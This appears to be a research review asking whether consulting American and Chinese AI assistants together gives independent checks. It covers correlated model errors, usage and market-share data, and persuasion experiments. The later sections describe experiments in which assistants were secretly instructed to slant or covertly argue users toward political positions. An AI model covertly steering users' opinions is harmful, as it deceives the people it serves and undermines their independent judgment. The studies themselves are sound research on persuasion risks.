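The most useful test of how much protection foreign models give would compare how often an American and a Chinese model make the same mistake with how often two American or two Chinese models do. No study of correlated errors appears to have published this comparison. Kim and colleagues compared pairs of models by company, architecture, size and accuracy, but not by country. They have released their data, so someone could use it to make the comparison.

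A fair comparison would have to use models of similar accuracy. The best Chinese models tend to be some months behind the best American ones, and a weaker model makes mistakes that a stronger one doesn't. Those mistakes could make it look more independent without offering the user anything useful.

The seven models in the World Cup forecasts form 21 pairs, 14 of which join models from different countries. The average correlation across all 21 pairs was 0.943, so the 14 international pairs must have averaged at least 0.91, even if the seven same-country pairs were perfectly correlated. In *Artificial Hivemind*, DeepSeek-V3's answers had a similarity of 0.82 with those of Alibaba's Qwen-Max and 0.81 with those of GPT-4o. These are only two pairs, and neither result measures errors.

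Fukui (2026), in *The Digital Afterlife of Empires*, compared the errors of DeepSeek-V3 and three American models. The models answered ten yes-or-no questions about each of 300 writing systems, such as whether people write the script from right to left. All four gave the same wrong answer to 172 of the 3,000 questions. Given their individual error rates, this would have happened about 5 times if their errors had been independent. Some questions are harder than others, which would account for some of the gap, as Jo and colleagues' work shows. The models also had very similar tendencies to say yes or no too often on particular kinds of question. The correlation was at least 0.85 for every pair of models, including the pairs with DeepSeek, but it was calculated from only ten kinds of question.

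Liu (2026), in *LLMs as a Jury*, found more encouraging results with Claude and three Chinese models, Qwen, DeepSeek and Kimi. The correlation between errors was 0.68 for repeated answers from one model, 0.52 for different sizes of Qwen, and 0.47 for models from different families. Changing the developer therefore lowered the correlation, but only slightly more than changing the size of Qwen did. The 0.47 figure combines pairs of Chinese models with pairs that include Claude.

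Even this much independence can be useful. On 30 competition mathematics problems, a majority vote among 12 answers from one Qwen model was right 37% of the time. Using the four-model panel to choose among the same 12 answers raised this to 57%. When all four models agreed on a problem from MATH-500, another mathematics test, they were right 99.5% of the time. But on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, they were right only 70% of the time when they agreed, and they were unanimously wrong on 14% of all questions. The panel's overall score on MMLU-Pro was only 46%, which is surprisingly low for such strong models, so some of the shared errors may come from how Liu ran the test.

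Models do not seem to divide mainly by country. *BioEVAL* (2026) grouped models by which bioengineering questions they answered correctly, and one group contained fast or simpler models from Google, OpenAI, Alibaba and the Chinese company Meituan. The best team of three was Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek and Kimi, whereas the top three in a simple ranking were Gemini and two versions of Grok. This suggests that Chinese models can improve a team, but the team was chosen and scored on the same 359 questions. *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd* (2026) found that the strongest general models made very similar forecasts, but that the American model Grok 4 differed more from the rest.

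American, Chinese and French models share some gaps in knowledge. In *NaijaFacts*, Afolabi, Kozodoi and colleagues (2026) asked models 100 questions about Nigerian population and health statistics. In English, the three American models averaged 28%, the two Chinese models 16.5% and the French model 17%. The American models scored 66% to 79% on matching questions about the United States and Britain, and did no better overall on American statistics than on British ones. Two small models adapted for Nigerian languages scored no more than 15% on the Nigerian questions.

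A Nigerian user would gain little by replacing an American model with a Chinese or French one. Using them together might help if they answered different questions correctly, but Afolabi and colleagues do not report how many questions at least one model answered correctly. The answers to 81 of the Nigerian questions come from one survey report, so a model that had not learned its contents would fail most of the test. The gap is specific to statistics. In a wider test covering 54 African countries, the best model scored 96% on culture and 98% on politics, but 26% on statistics.

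If nationality is a weak guide, a user might choose assistants that give noticeably different answers. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, tested whether such models share fewer errors. They measured how much 38 models from 20 providers differed in their answers to open-ended requests, then checked which pairs chose the same wrong answers on ten unrelated tests. Pairs whose answers differed more in meaning did not clearly share fewer errors.

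Differences in how the models put their text together predicted shared errors somewhat better. Tieman and Markou measured these differences with file compression, since two texts with common patterns take up less space when compressed together. They corrected for length and for how often each character appeared. Pairs that differed more on this measure shared fewer errors, with a modest correlation of −0.22 after adjusting for accuracy and meaning. When they used the measure to pick varied teams of five, majority votes were wrong on 11.4 questions in 100, compared with 12.7 for equally accurate teams. Choosing for variety therefore removed only about one wrong answer in ten, and an ordinary user, who can't make this measurement, would probably do worse.

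### Agreement without a right answer

Questions of value have no answer key. If three assistants all say that adults have no duty to take in their elderly parents, a researcher has no correct answer to compare theirs with, and so cannot identify errors. The researcher therefore cannot calculate an error correlation or an effective number of sources.

Researchers can instead compare the models with people, as Haslett and colleagues did. If people in one country are split 60 to 40 on whether adults have this duty, and ten models all take the majority's side, the models are clearly less varied than the people. But as Jo and colleagues point out, using a human baseline means choosing a particular population and a particular idea of diversity. The same ten models might look uniform compared with the whole world but quite normal compared with graduates of one university. More variety is also not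 always better. If a tenth of some population defended slavery, few people would want one assistant in ten to defend it too.

Some questions that look factual also depend on disputed definitions. Nearly 44% of the unanimous errors in Fukui's test concerned whether a writing system was "used for religion". Fukui accepts that well-informed historians could disagree about the correct answers. When the models disagree with the answer key, the score therefore depends on whose definition the researcher adopted. Without the religion questions, 97 unanimous errors remained.

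Results about facts also don't show whether models share values. Two models can make the same factual errors and still take opposite sides on Taiwan, and models that make very different factual errors could share a moral outlook.

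## Usage records and surveys: how many people consult more than one model

Most Americans who use AI apps open only one of them regularly. Apptopia's *GenAI Chatbots* (2026) reports that in the second quarter of 2026, 86% of US users used one assistant app, 11% used two and 3% used three or more. A survey by Inflection AI, a small American developer, seems to show the opposite. Its *State of Consumer AI Research Report 2026* (2026) gives an average of 4.2 assistants per user and suggests that it may already be too late for any assistant to become the only one people use.

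### What each source counts

Apptopia, which sells estimates of mobile app use, counted an app only if the person opened it at least five times in a month. It found more people using several apps in an earlier count, which included apps opened just once. Fortune (2026) probably took the figure of one in five users that it reported in February from that earlier count.

Apptopia's figures leave out websites, so someone who has ChatGPT on her phone and uses Claude in a browser at work counts as using one assistant. This could matter a lot, because apps accounted for only an estimated 38% of ChatGPT's combined web and app users in the United States in May 2026, and 29% of Claude's. These estimates come from the web-traffic company Similarweb and appear in *Top AI Chatbots by Market Share November 2026* (2026), a report by the marketing agency Momentic.

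Inflection's count is much looser. The company surveyed 1,000 Americans who had used a chatbot in the past week, recruiting them through Prolific, a site that pays people to answer questionnaires (Kaye, 2026, *Who's Actually Using Chatbots in 2026?*). They listed every assistant they used or had ever used regularly, including any they had since given up. The list also included Apple's Siri, which 45% chose. For assistants used at least once a day, the average was only 1.8 and the median was 1, so at least half of respondents used no more than one daily. Inflection has a commercial reason to stress the larger number, since it argues in its report that the trend leaves room for specialised assistants.

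Three other surveys fall in between. In March 2026, Ipsos (2026) asked a random sample of 2,021 US adults which AI services they had used in the past week. Pew Research Center asked Americans in February 2026 which chatbots they ever use. In late 2025, *Beyond Benchmarks* (Awan, Munaf and Noor, 2026) surveyed people mainly through Reddit forums about AI and productivity, and about 80% of them used AI daily.

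The average number of services per user in the Ipsos and Pew surveys is roughly the sum of the percentages for all the services divided by the percentage of adults who use any. The Ipsos percentages add up to 85, and 50% of adults had used at least one service, which gives 1.7 services per user.

| What counts as use | People covered | Average number of assistants |
|---|---|---|
| Opening an app at least five times in a month | US app users (Apptopia) | About 1.2 |
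| Any use in the past week | US adults who use AI (Ipsos) | About 1.7 |
| "Ever use" | US adults who use chatbots (Pew) | About 2.4 |
| Active use in the past six months | Keen users in 37 countries (Awan and colleagues) | 2.8 |
| Regular use, now or in the past | Paid US survey panel (Inflection) | 4.2 |

The average rises as the definition of use gets looser, and the people in the last two samples are also keener on technology than the general public. The stricter counts are more relevant to lock-in, because an assistant that someone tried last year and no longer uses can't correct what she reads today.

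Even the Ipsos average overstates how many assistants people choose to consult. Of those who had used Google's Gemini, 47% had seen an AI summary above ordinary search results, while only 39% had typed a question into Gemini itself. Two products can also run on the same model. Microsoft's Copilot uses OpenAI's models as well as Microsoft's own, so a person who checks ChatGPT against Copilot may get both answers from OpenAI's models. Perplexity also passes questions to other companies' models.

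### Different tasks or the same question

Many people who use two assistants give them different work. *Platform choice, privacy, and task allocation in the consumer AI assistant market*, a study by the marketing software company Profound, found that 7% of American AI users have Claude as their main assistant, but that Claude gets 33% of coding tasks. *How people are using GenAI chatbots*, an analysis of web traffic published by the OECD, found that Claude and Copilot users are more likely to visit LinkedIn and the programming site GitHub, while ChatGPT and Gemini users are more likely to visit YouTube and Instagram. Someone who uses Claude only for code and ChatGPT only for planning holidays doesn't see how their answers to the same question differ.

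Some people use two assistants for the same kind of task. PYMNTS's *ChatGPT Leads as Consumers Build Their Own AI Toolkits* reports that 70% of AI users turned to ChatGPT for learning and self-improvement and 60% turned to Gemini. If both figures describe the same group, at least 30% must have used both, because the percentages add up to 130. The same calculation gives at least 17% for shopping. PYMNTS says consumers switch assistants by task, but its figures hardly support this, since Gemini was only 3 to 12 points behind ChatGPT on every task listed. However, a person who learns Spanish with ChatGPT and chemistry with Gemini would count as using both for learning.

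Web traffic provides more indirect evidence. EMARKETER's *Inside the genAI traffic pattern that's causing ChatGPT to lose out* reports that Claude received 3.2% of visits made after leaving ChatGPT's website over a recent 30-day period, up from a six-month average of 2.1%. Some of these people may have been checking an answer, and others may have run out of free messages. In the Ipsos survey, 34% of AI users said they had to wait before sending more messages at least once or twice a month. Awan and colleagues found that Claude users who used more assistants tended to be less satisfied with Claude, which suggests that some were looking for a replacement.

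Surveys about how people check AI answers are more relevant to the question. TechTarget's *90% of patients re-check AI chatbot health info with other sources* describes a survey of more than 2,000 patients by the medical reference publisher Merck Manuals. To check health information from AI, 41% asked a health professional, 39% used other online platforms such as Google, 37% looked at the sources the AI had cited, and 32% searched academic or medical databases. BetaNews' *Americans increasingly verify AI chatbot answers using Google or other sources* reports that in a survey by the chatbot developer ChatOn, 48% asked follow-up questions and 39% looked the answer up on Google or elsewhere.

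Neither article lists a second assistant as a way to check answers, although "other online platforms" and "elsewhere" could include one. A follow-up question goes to the same model, which may just repeat its mistake. Google searches now often begin with a summary from Gemini, so some ChatGPT users get a second model's answer without looking for one, though both models are American.

There appears to be no published figure for how many people put the same question to two assistants, or to assistants from two countries. A company's records can't show this, because the company doesn't see what its users ask elsewhere. A survey could ask people, but none of these surveys did.

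### Americans who use Chinese assistants

The Ipsos survey sets an upper limit on how many people in the United States consult assistants from two countries. In the past week, 1% of adults had used DeepSeek, which is about 2% of those who had used any AI service. Another 2% of adults had used a service not on the survey's list. If all of those services were foreign, and everyone who used them or DeepSeek also used an American assistant, about 6% of weekly users would have consulted assistants from two countries. The real figure is probably much lower, and the share who asked both assistants the same question must be lower still.

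Similarweb estimated that DeepSeek had 2.6 million US users on the web and 0.8 million in the app in May 2026. Some people may have used both, so the total is between 2.6 and 3.4 million, or roughly 1% of American adults.

Usage is different among enthusiasts. In Awan and colleagues' survey, 24.5% of respondents had used DeepSeek in the past six months, and 12.7% had used the assistant from the French company Mistral. Fewer than a fifth had used only one assistant, so many of the DeepSeek users had probably also used an American one.

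Few respondents seem to have gone to DeepSeek for a Chinese point of view. Its users gave recommendations from other people as their most important reason for choosing it, and 93% of them were on the free plan. The questionnaire listed nine reasons for choosing an assistant, but getting a second opinion or a foreign perspective was not among them. The closest was the assistant's policy on censorship and content, which mattered most to users of Grok.

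Even a few million users could include journalists and researchers who compare assistants and publish the results for others, but usage data don't measure how many people read those results.

### Market shares

An assistant's market share depends heavily on whether the source counts visits or people. The table combines Similarweb's worldwide estimates, as Momentic reports them, with the percentages in Pew Research Center's *Americans report using ChatGPT far more than other chatbots* (2026).

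| Assistant | Share of web visits, worldwide, October 2026 | Monthly web visitors, worldwide, September 2026 | US adults who ever use it, February 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 56.6% | 493 million | 44% |
| Gemini | 24.7% | 313 million | 24% |
| Claude | 11.7% | 119 million | 6% |
| DeepSeek | 3.5% | 43 million | Not listed |
| Grok | 1.9% | 31 million | 8% |
| Perplexity | 0.8% | 17 million | Not listed |
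| Copilot | 0.7% | 14 million | 17% |
| Meta AI | Not counted | Not counted | 14% |

Copilot has less than 1% of web visits, but 17% of American adults use it, mostly because it is built into Windows and Microsoft's office software. The visitor figures count a person once for every assistant she uses, so adding them up overstates the total number of users.

ChatGPT's lead is smaller when companies count users rather than visits, because its users return more often than those of other assistants. According to PYMNTS, the analytics company Sensor Tower put ChatGPT's share of users worldwide at 46.4% at the end of May 2026, Gemini's at 27.7% and Claude's at 10.3%. ChatGPT's share of web visits that month was 53.7%.

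Survey estimates also differ. Pew Research Center's *About half of U.S. adults now use AI chatbots* (2026) reports that 49% ever use one, up from 33% in 2024. Ipsos found that almost the same share had used one in the past week alone. PPC Land's *65% of Americans now use AI weekly* reports a higher figure from Edison Research for May, with Gemini's weekly use rising from 25% to 38% of adults in three months. Some of that increase may be real, but it could also depend on whether people count the summaries in Google's search results. Epoch AI's *Polling on AI usage* (2026), which describes a newer monthly survey, warns that even small changes in wording may affect how people report their use.

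### Concentration by company and by country

The concentration index, the sum of squared market shares, needs shares that add up to 100%. Survey figures don't, because one person can use several assistants, but each web visit belongs to one site. For the seven assistants in October 2026, the index by company is:

56.6² + 24.7² + 11.7² + 3.5² + 1.9² + 0.8² + 0.7² ≈ 3,970

Six of the seven companies are American. Adding their shares together before squaring gives the index by home country:

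96.4² + 3.5² ≈ 9,300

Dividing 10,000 by the index gives the number of equal-sized competitors that would produce the same index. The market is as concentrated as one with about 2.5 equal competitors when measured by company, and about 1.1, close to a monopoly, when measured by country.

Momentic's earlier figures show how the two measures have changed:

| Month | Index by company | Index by country |
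|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | 6,040 | 7,890 |
| October 2025 | 5,580 | 9,180 |
| October 2026 | 3,970 | 9,300 |

ChatGPT's share of visits fell from 76.5% to 56.6%, so competition between companies has increased a great deal. But Gemini and Claude gained most of what it lost, so almost all of the variety web users gained was American. DeepSeek had 12.1% of visits in February 2025, just after it suddenly became famous, and has had between 3% and 5% since late 2025. No European assistant appears in the figures, which leave out sites with fewer than about 50 million visits a month.

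The figures also leave out Doubao, Ernie and Qwen, three of the most important assistants in China. Including them would lower the index by country, possibly by a lot. If Chinese assistants had 30% of the world's visits, for example, the index would be 70² + 30² = 5,800.

A lower worldwide index would not necessarily mean that each person uses assistants from more countries. Suppose half the world's users had only American assistants and the other half had only Chinese ones. The index by country would be 5,000, the lowest possible for two countries, but nobody would compare the two. Shares within each country are therefore more useful. In the United States, DeepSeek had 1.0% of visits in October 2026, which gives an index by country of about 9,800. In Japan, it had 0.1% in September.

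### Where Chinese assistants are common

Of the 19 countries for which Momentic gives figures, Russia had the most even split between American and Chinese assistants. In September 2026, ChatGPT had 43.6% of visits from Russia to the seven assistants, and DeepSeek had 32.1%. The index by country was about 5,640, but the data don't include Russia's own assistants.

Microsoft has published estimates of DeepSeek's share in more countries. ClickOrlando's *DeepSeek's AI gains traction in developing nations, Microsoft report says* (2026) gives 89% for China, 56% for Belarus and 49% for Cuba. Euronews (2026) gives 43% for Russia and says DeepSeek also did well in Syria, Iran and some African countries, including Ethiopia, Zimbabwe and Uganda. Microsoft sells a competing assistant and has banned its employees from using DeepSeek. Its figure for Russia is higher than Similarweb's later one, but the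 two companies may be measuring different things, so this doesn't show that DeepSeek has declined there.

DeepSeek's free chatbot helps it in these countries because it appeals to people who can't afford a subscription, according to EMARKETER's *DeepSeek is reshaping AI adoption in the developing world*. Microsoft's *AI Diffusion Report 2025 H2* (2026) says that partnerships with companies such as the Chinese phone maker Huawei have also helped DeepSeek in Africa. ClickOrlando notes that DeepSeek is strong where American services face restrictions or access to foreign technology is limited.

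That last reason is a problem for triangulation. The audits showed that DeepSeek users have the most to gain from a second assistant, at least on Chinese politics, but many of them live where it is hardest to get one. ChatGPT's large share in Russia shows that restrictions don't keep everyone out. And because few people in Belarus and Cuba use AI at all, DeepSeek's high share there may represent a small number of users.

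China is largely a separate market, and worldwide data reveal little about it. ChatGPT had 17.7% of Chinese visits to the seven assistants in September 2026, but this greatly overstates its position because the figure leaves out domestic assistants such as Doubao, which Momentic says are larger there than any of the seven. For the same reason, Microsoft's 89% for DeepSeek is hard to interpret as a share of the whole Chinese market. None of these sources shows how many people in China compare a domestic assistant with a foreign one.

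### Chinese models inside other products

Market shares for assistants leave out people who use a Chinese model through another company's product. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a paper for a commission that advises the US Congress on China, counts more than 100,000 models that other developers made by modifying Alibaba's Qwen. These models formed the largest such family on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open models.

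Price is one reason for companies to choose Chinese models. Luong compares Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 with OpenAI's GPT-5.2 in January 2026. The two models scored the same on a combined index of performance tests, but Kimi cost $1.20 per million tokens (the pieces of text a model processes) and GPT-5.2 cost $4.81. A company can also avoid sending its customers' data to China by running an open-weight model on its own computers.

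Nobody seems to have counted the people who use Chinese models in this way. The number of modified models is a poor guide to how many people use them, because some have no users and others may serve millions. Download counts are no better, since a company may download a model repeatedly, or download it once and build a popular product on it.

Indirect use probably does little for triangulation, however common it is. A traveller who asks a booking site's assistant about a refund may be using Qwen, but she is unlikely to ask it about Taiwan. If she does, she has no reason to think that the answer comes from a Chinese model. If she then checked it against DeepSeek, another Chinese model, she could mistake their agreement for independent confirmation. Users of the Japanese models built on Qwen could make the same mistake.

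### Why people stay with one assistant

Defaults partly explain which AI models people use. PYMNTS found that 73% of people who use AI platforms on Android phones use Gemini, compared with 49% on iPhones, and attributed the gap to Google's placement of Gemini on Android. Some of the gap may also exist because people who buy Android phones like Google's products more. Microsoft benefits from defaults too. In the Ipsos survey, 61% of Copilot users had used it inside another Microsoft product, such as Word or Excel.

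Similarweb's *AI Search Stats 2026* (2026) describes a similar pattern at Google. The AI summaries that appear automatically in search results have kept growing, while use of AI Mode, which people have to select, has levelled off and begun to fall. People seem to accept AI in a tool they already use more readily than they seek out a new one.

Habit also matters. In Awan and colleagues' survey, 100 of the 139 people who rated ChatGPT said it was the first AI assistant they had used. They rated their satisfaction with it at 4.16 out of 5 on average, compared with 2.82 among the 39 who had started with another assistant. Awan and colleagues suggest that people judge later assistants against the first one they get used to, but people who started elsewhere may already have found something to dislike about ChatGPT. PYMNTS's *The First Chatbot Consumers Try May Be the One They Stick With* argues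 that most people meet AI through one main product and are unlikely to compare it with others unless they notice a clear difference in what it can do.

People who try a second assistant usually keep using the first. Apptopia compared the 30 days before and after people downloaded a new app, for four combinations of ChatGPT, Claude and Grok. In three of them, people kept using the new app and spent more time each day in the old one than before. In the fourth, ChatGPT users who downloaded Claude spent 13.5% less time in ChatGPT. Having both apps makes it easy to compare them.

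Apptopia says that people who use only one assistant do so because the assistants are very similar and rivals soon copy any new feature. This is a good reason not to bother with a second for recipes and emails. But it also means that people choose an assistant based on the tasks where models are most alike, and may never find out that the models differ on some political subjects.

*Five kinds of AI assistant chatbot users, and the emerging chatbot roles* (Kaye) divides Inflection's respondents by what they look for in a chatbot. One group, 23% of respondents, uses whatever free assistant is most convenient. Another 21% want a single assistant for everything and stay loyal to it, while 24% choose carefully among several. For the first group, the phone maker or software company effectively makes the choice. Someone in this group might get Gemini on an Android phone in Brazil or DeepSeek on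 a Huawei phone in Ethiopia, and in either case would use only one country's model.

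## Experiments on people who meet conflicting sources

Very few people seem to ask AI assistants from two countries the same question. Experiments can test whether people seek out a different source when it is free and easy to reach, and whether using it changes what they believe. The best evidence on access comes from websites that the Chinese government blocks, because nobody appears to have run a similar experiment with assistants.

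### Free access to blocked news in Beijing

Chen and Yang (2019), in *The Impact of Media Censorship*, gave university students in Beijing free access to the uncensored internet for 18 months. This is the closest test of whether access alone is enough. The researchers randomly chose which students got access, gave many of them no encouragement to read anything in particular, and could see which foreign sites they visited. The students who received no encouragement were much like someone who can open a foreign AI assistant at any time but has no special reason to.

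Chen and Yang recruited 1,807 students and set aside the 331 who already had a tool for getting around the Great Firewall. They gave 963 of the other 1,476 a free subscription to such a tool, which normally cost $25 a month. For four months, they also encouraged 650 of these students to read foreign news. They sent newsletters about foreign news sites for the first two months. Over the next two months, students could earn $2.50 in each of four quizzes by finding an answer on the front page of the New York Times's Chinese edition.

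Access alone had almost no effect on the news that students read. Only 55% of students without encouragement activated the tool, although 86% of those who won a free video-streaming account activated the account within a week. Active users averaged 79 minutes a day on foreign websites, but more than half of this time went to Google, YouTube, Facebook and Twitter, and almost none to foreign news sites. Encryption hid what they read or watched on those four services, but their time on foreign sites did not rise when there was more politically sensitive news, which suggests that they weren't following it there.

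The newsletters made no difference either, so ignorance of foreign newspapers was probably not the main obstacle. The quizzes did increase reading. Students who had activated the tool read the New York Times for an average of 5.6 minutes a week while the quizzes were running, and much of the increase lasted for the remaining 13 months. Over that period, encouraged students spent 3.4 more minutes a week on the site than students with access alone, counting those who never activated the tool. For comparison, even paying subscribers in the United States averaged only 12.9 minutes a week. In the week when newspapers published the Panama Papers, leaked documents about offshore wealth, the encouraged students read more than two and a half times as much as usual.

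Reading foreign news also changed what students believed. They learned more about censored events, and became more pessimistic about China's economy, more sceptical of its government and more likely to want changes in its institutions. They were no more likely to plan to protest. On a ranking that combined all these outcomes, access and encouragement together moved the median student moderately, from the 47th percentile to the 55th.

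Only some of this knowledge reached other students. If a student read foreign news and knew about a censored event, a roommate was 12.7 percentage points more likely to know about it too. In a simulation Chen and Yang based on their results, giving many more students access did not spread sensitive news through the whole student population, but giving every student both access and encouragement did. Yang told the American Economic Association that people need to be told where to look.

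The students were not typical of China. Most attended an elite university, and about 69% already said they did not completely trust the central government. Assistants also differ from newspapers. Someone who already uses a foreign assistant for homework can easily ask it a political question. But readers can learn from a front page about events they would not know to ask an assistant about, and for these events a foreign assistant might help even less than a foreign newspaper.

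The encouraged students did not go on to read a second foreign news site regularly, so people may settle for one outside source rather than triangulate. When some students realised that the government had blocked The Economist in April 2016, they spent significantly more time reading it. An AI assistant's refusal might make people curious in the same way.

### Paying Fox News viewers to watch CNN

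The political scientists David Broockman and Joshua Kalla recruited 763 regular Fox News viewers, who typically watched the conservative channel for about 14 hours a week, according to Fortune (2022). In September 2020, they paid more than 300 of them $15 an hour to watch its rival, CNN, and quizzed them on what they had seen. Columbia Journalism Review reports that these viewers averaged nearly six hours of CNN a week for more than three weeks. At the time, CNN was focusing on Covid and the integrity of the coming election, and Fox on race and protests.

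Watching CNN had large effects on what the viewers knew and believed about current events and moderated their political attitudes, according to *Watching Opposing News Causes Learning and Moderates Attitudes*, a summary of Broockman and Kalla's 2025 paper. Broockman and Kalla attribute this to what they call partisan coverage filtering. Picot explains in *Priority Theme Spotlight* that a network chooses which information to report based on whether it helps the network's side. Like the students in Beijing, these viewers learned things that their usual source had left out.

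Some of the viewers watched CNN in addition to Fox. Truth or Fiction quotes Broockman and Kalla as saying that they never told the viewers to stop watching Fox, and some recorded its programmes to watch later. This makes the experiment more relevant to people who might add a second AI assistant without giving up the first.

The effects may not last once the payments stop. According to PolitiFact, Broockman said that partisan media are powerful partly because their audiences "don't want to watch alternatives". The Beijing students kept reading after their incentive ended, but they had discovered a source they barely knew, whereas Fox viewers had presumably chosen for years not to watch CNN. The experiment also involved much more exposure than triangulation normally would, since six hours of television a week covers dozens of subjects, while reading a second assistant's answer takes a minute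 or two and covers one.

People may distrust an opposing source partly because they are unfamiliar with it. *When Unfamiliarity Breeds Contempt* (2021), which combines survey answers with web-browsing records, reports that Americans are hostile to news outlets they associate with the other party but rarely see. Exposure that contradicts their stereotypes can improve their opinion of these outlets. Chen and Yang likewise found that reading foreign news increased students' trust in it. Someone who uses a Chinese assistant for translation might therefore come to trust it on other subjects. Comparing assistants would then be more likely to change the user's mind, but the Chinese assistant's propaganda would also be more convincing.

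### How far one slanted assistant moves people

Fisher, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making*, tested whether an assistant's political slant influences its users. They gave 299 American Democrats and Republicans a version of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 with hidden instructions to be liberal, conservative or neutral. In one task, participants used it to learn about obscure political topics, such as covenant marriage, which is harder to end than a standard marriage. In the other, they played a mayor dividing money among education, welfare, public safety and services for veterans.

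People moved towards the assistant's political views, even when these opposed their own party's. After talking to the conservative assistant, Democrats cut education's share of the budget by an average of 5.7 percentage points and raised veterans' share by 5.5. After talking to the liberal one, Republicans cut public safety's share by 6.6 points and raised education's by 5. Conversations averaged only five exchanges. The slanted assistants used much the same persuasion techniques as the neutral one but stressed different considerations. For example, the conservative assistant talked more about security.

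The supposedly neutral assistant also shifted both Democrats and Republicans in a liberal direction on topics that liberals tend to support, and the liberal assistant had no further effect. An experiment that uses an ordinary assistant as its neutral baseline therefore cannot detect any influence that assistant shares with the slanted one.

GPT-3.5 is now very old, and newer models can be highly persuasive when people argue with them. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) found that leading models were more persuasive than people with proven persuasive skill or long professional experience. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, tested Claude, Gemini, GPT and Grok on the minimum wage and on college tuition for illegal immigrants, and found that Claude tended to be the most persuasive. A user who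 hears opposing arguments from two assistants might therefore side with the more persuasive one, whether or not it is more accurate.

But people in these experiments discuss politics because a researcher has asked them to. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, studied what happens when an assistant tries to persuade people during more ordinary use. They built an assistant that ran on DeepSeek and Claude models, and they paid 3,160 American voters to use it regularly. After four weeks, they secretly instructed some users' assistants to argue against the user's view on universal basic income (a regular government payment to everyone) whenever the subject fitted naturally into a conversation. Other people used the assistant normally for all eight weeks, and some of them then had one openly persuasive conversation about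 basic income.

| | Eight weeks of hidden persuasion | One open conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Change in opinion, in standard deviations | 0.034 | 0.36 |
| Change in support in a hypothetical vote | 1 percentage point | 21 percentage points |

The hidden effect was so small partly because the subject rarely came up. After five weeks, only a third of the people with the persuasive assistant had seen any mention of basic income. Velez and colleagues then added an economics story and suggested topics to everyone's home page, which raised the figure to 60% by the end. Even among people who received the arguments, the estimated effect was only 0.068 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how much people's answers normally vary). A passing remark in a conversation about something else seems to persuade much less than a sustained argument.

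Velez and colleagues cite an Anthropic analysis in which only about 5.75% of American conversations with Claude touched on politics, public policy or social issues in the last week of September 2026. This low share is reassuring about a company that secretly promotes one policy. But someone who rarely discusses politics with one assistant will probably rarely discuss it with two, so a foreign assistant will have few chances to correct a political belief.

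The experiment also tested only one issue for eight weeks, through instructions added to a finished model. A slant acquired in training could affect thousands of answers over many years. Small effects might then add up, although Velez and colleagues found no clear sign of this in the weekly surveys. In a separate test, they paid users to discuss social media with an assistant instructed to present it favourably. This shifted opinions by 0.17 standard deviations, and the shift was still 0.10 three weeks later.

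### Whether noticing the slant helps

Comparing assistants could make their slants easier to notice, but this would protect users only if they then discounted what they read. In Fisher and colleagues' experiment, 54% of the people with a slanted assistant recognised the slant, and the researchers found no sign that the assistant influenced them less than it influenced the others. The test was too small to rule out a moderate benefit, and the people who noticed may have differed from the rest in other ways. People seemed slightly harder to influence if they said they knew more about AI than most, but only on some questions.

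Newer work is more encouraging. Velez and colleagues cite two 2026 papers. DiGiuseppe and Robison report that models persuade people less when people see them as politically biased, and Orchinik and Rand report that a brief lesson about AI helps protect people from political persuasion. In Velez and colleagues' own experiment, people with the persuasive assistant were slightly more likely to call it biased and slightly less willing to keep using it, though they trusted it about as much as other users trusted theirs.

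Omissions are harder for readers to correct for than exaggerations. Chen and Yang observe that Chinese citizens have some awareness of censorship but still cannot fully correct for it. Readers who know that a newspaper exaggerates can tone down its claims, but if they know only that it leaves things out, they need a second source to learn what is missing.

Users may also notice the wrong slant. *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics* (Harrison, 2025) describes a study by the political scientists Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall. They put 30 political questions to 24 models from eight companies and had more than 10,000 Americans rate the answers. On 18 of the questions, both Democrats and Republicans saw nearly all the models' answers as left-leaning. Respondents rated OpenAI's models as the most slanted, followed by those of Elon Musk's xAI, which advertises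 its commitment to unbiased answers. On average, they saw Google's and DeepSeek's models as neutral.

The questions were about American issues such as school vouchers and birthright citizenship, where there is little reason to expect DeepSeek to favor Beijing. An American who tested DeepSeek on such questions could reasonably find it fair and then trust it too much on Taiwan. One of Alibaba's models even gave an answer in favor of abolishing the death penalty, which China still uses, and raters saw the answer as left-leaning.

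When the researchers instructed models to be neutral, people trusted the answers more and were more willing to use the model. Harrison notes that neutral answers could also reinforce the status quo. Such answers present the positions people already debate, so a view with few supporters may never appear. If several companies train for this kind of neutrality because users like it, their assistants could become both more trusted and more alike.

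### Whether models' errors reach human forecasters

If people rely on assistants that share the same errors, those errors should eventually appear in people's own judgments. Spiro looked for this effect on the forecasting site Metaculus, using 179 questions that were open both before and after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Spiro tested whether the site's combined human forecast moved towards the forecasts of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini.

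The human forecast moved towards the models' forecasts, but it also moved towards the eventual outcomes, as forecasts usually do when news comes in. After Spiro allowed for this, the human forecast had closed only about 2.3% of the gap. The margin of error runs from closing 7.3% of the gap to widening it by 2.7%, so the data are consistent with the models having no influence.

This is very weak evidence that people resist models' errors. The test had only about a 23% chance of detecting an effect of the size it found. Metaculus forecasters were also much more accurate than the models, so they had little reason to copy them. More seriously, Spiro took the later human forecasts from early 2023, before GPT-4o and the other models in the study existed, so no forecaster could have consulted them. A fair test would need forecasts from people who had access to these models, preferably people with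 less expertise.

Spiro also compared people's errors with the models' across five subjects. Before ChatGPT, people on Metaculus overestimated the chance of technological events by 25 percentage points on average, almost exactly as much as the models did. The overall pattern of errors was also similar, which suggests that the models learned common human errors from their training text, though with so few subjects the similarity could be partly luck. Spiro mainly worries that a model will confirm mistakes people already make, when a colleague who disagreed might have prompted them to think again. A test that measures only changes in people's forecasts would miss this.

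### Several answers side by side

Nobody appears to have published the most direct experiment on triangulation, which would show people how an American and a Chinese model answer the same political question and measure their opinions before and after. The closest experiments use factual questions or predictions, and the answers often come from a single model.

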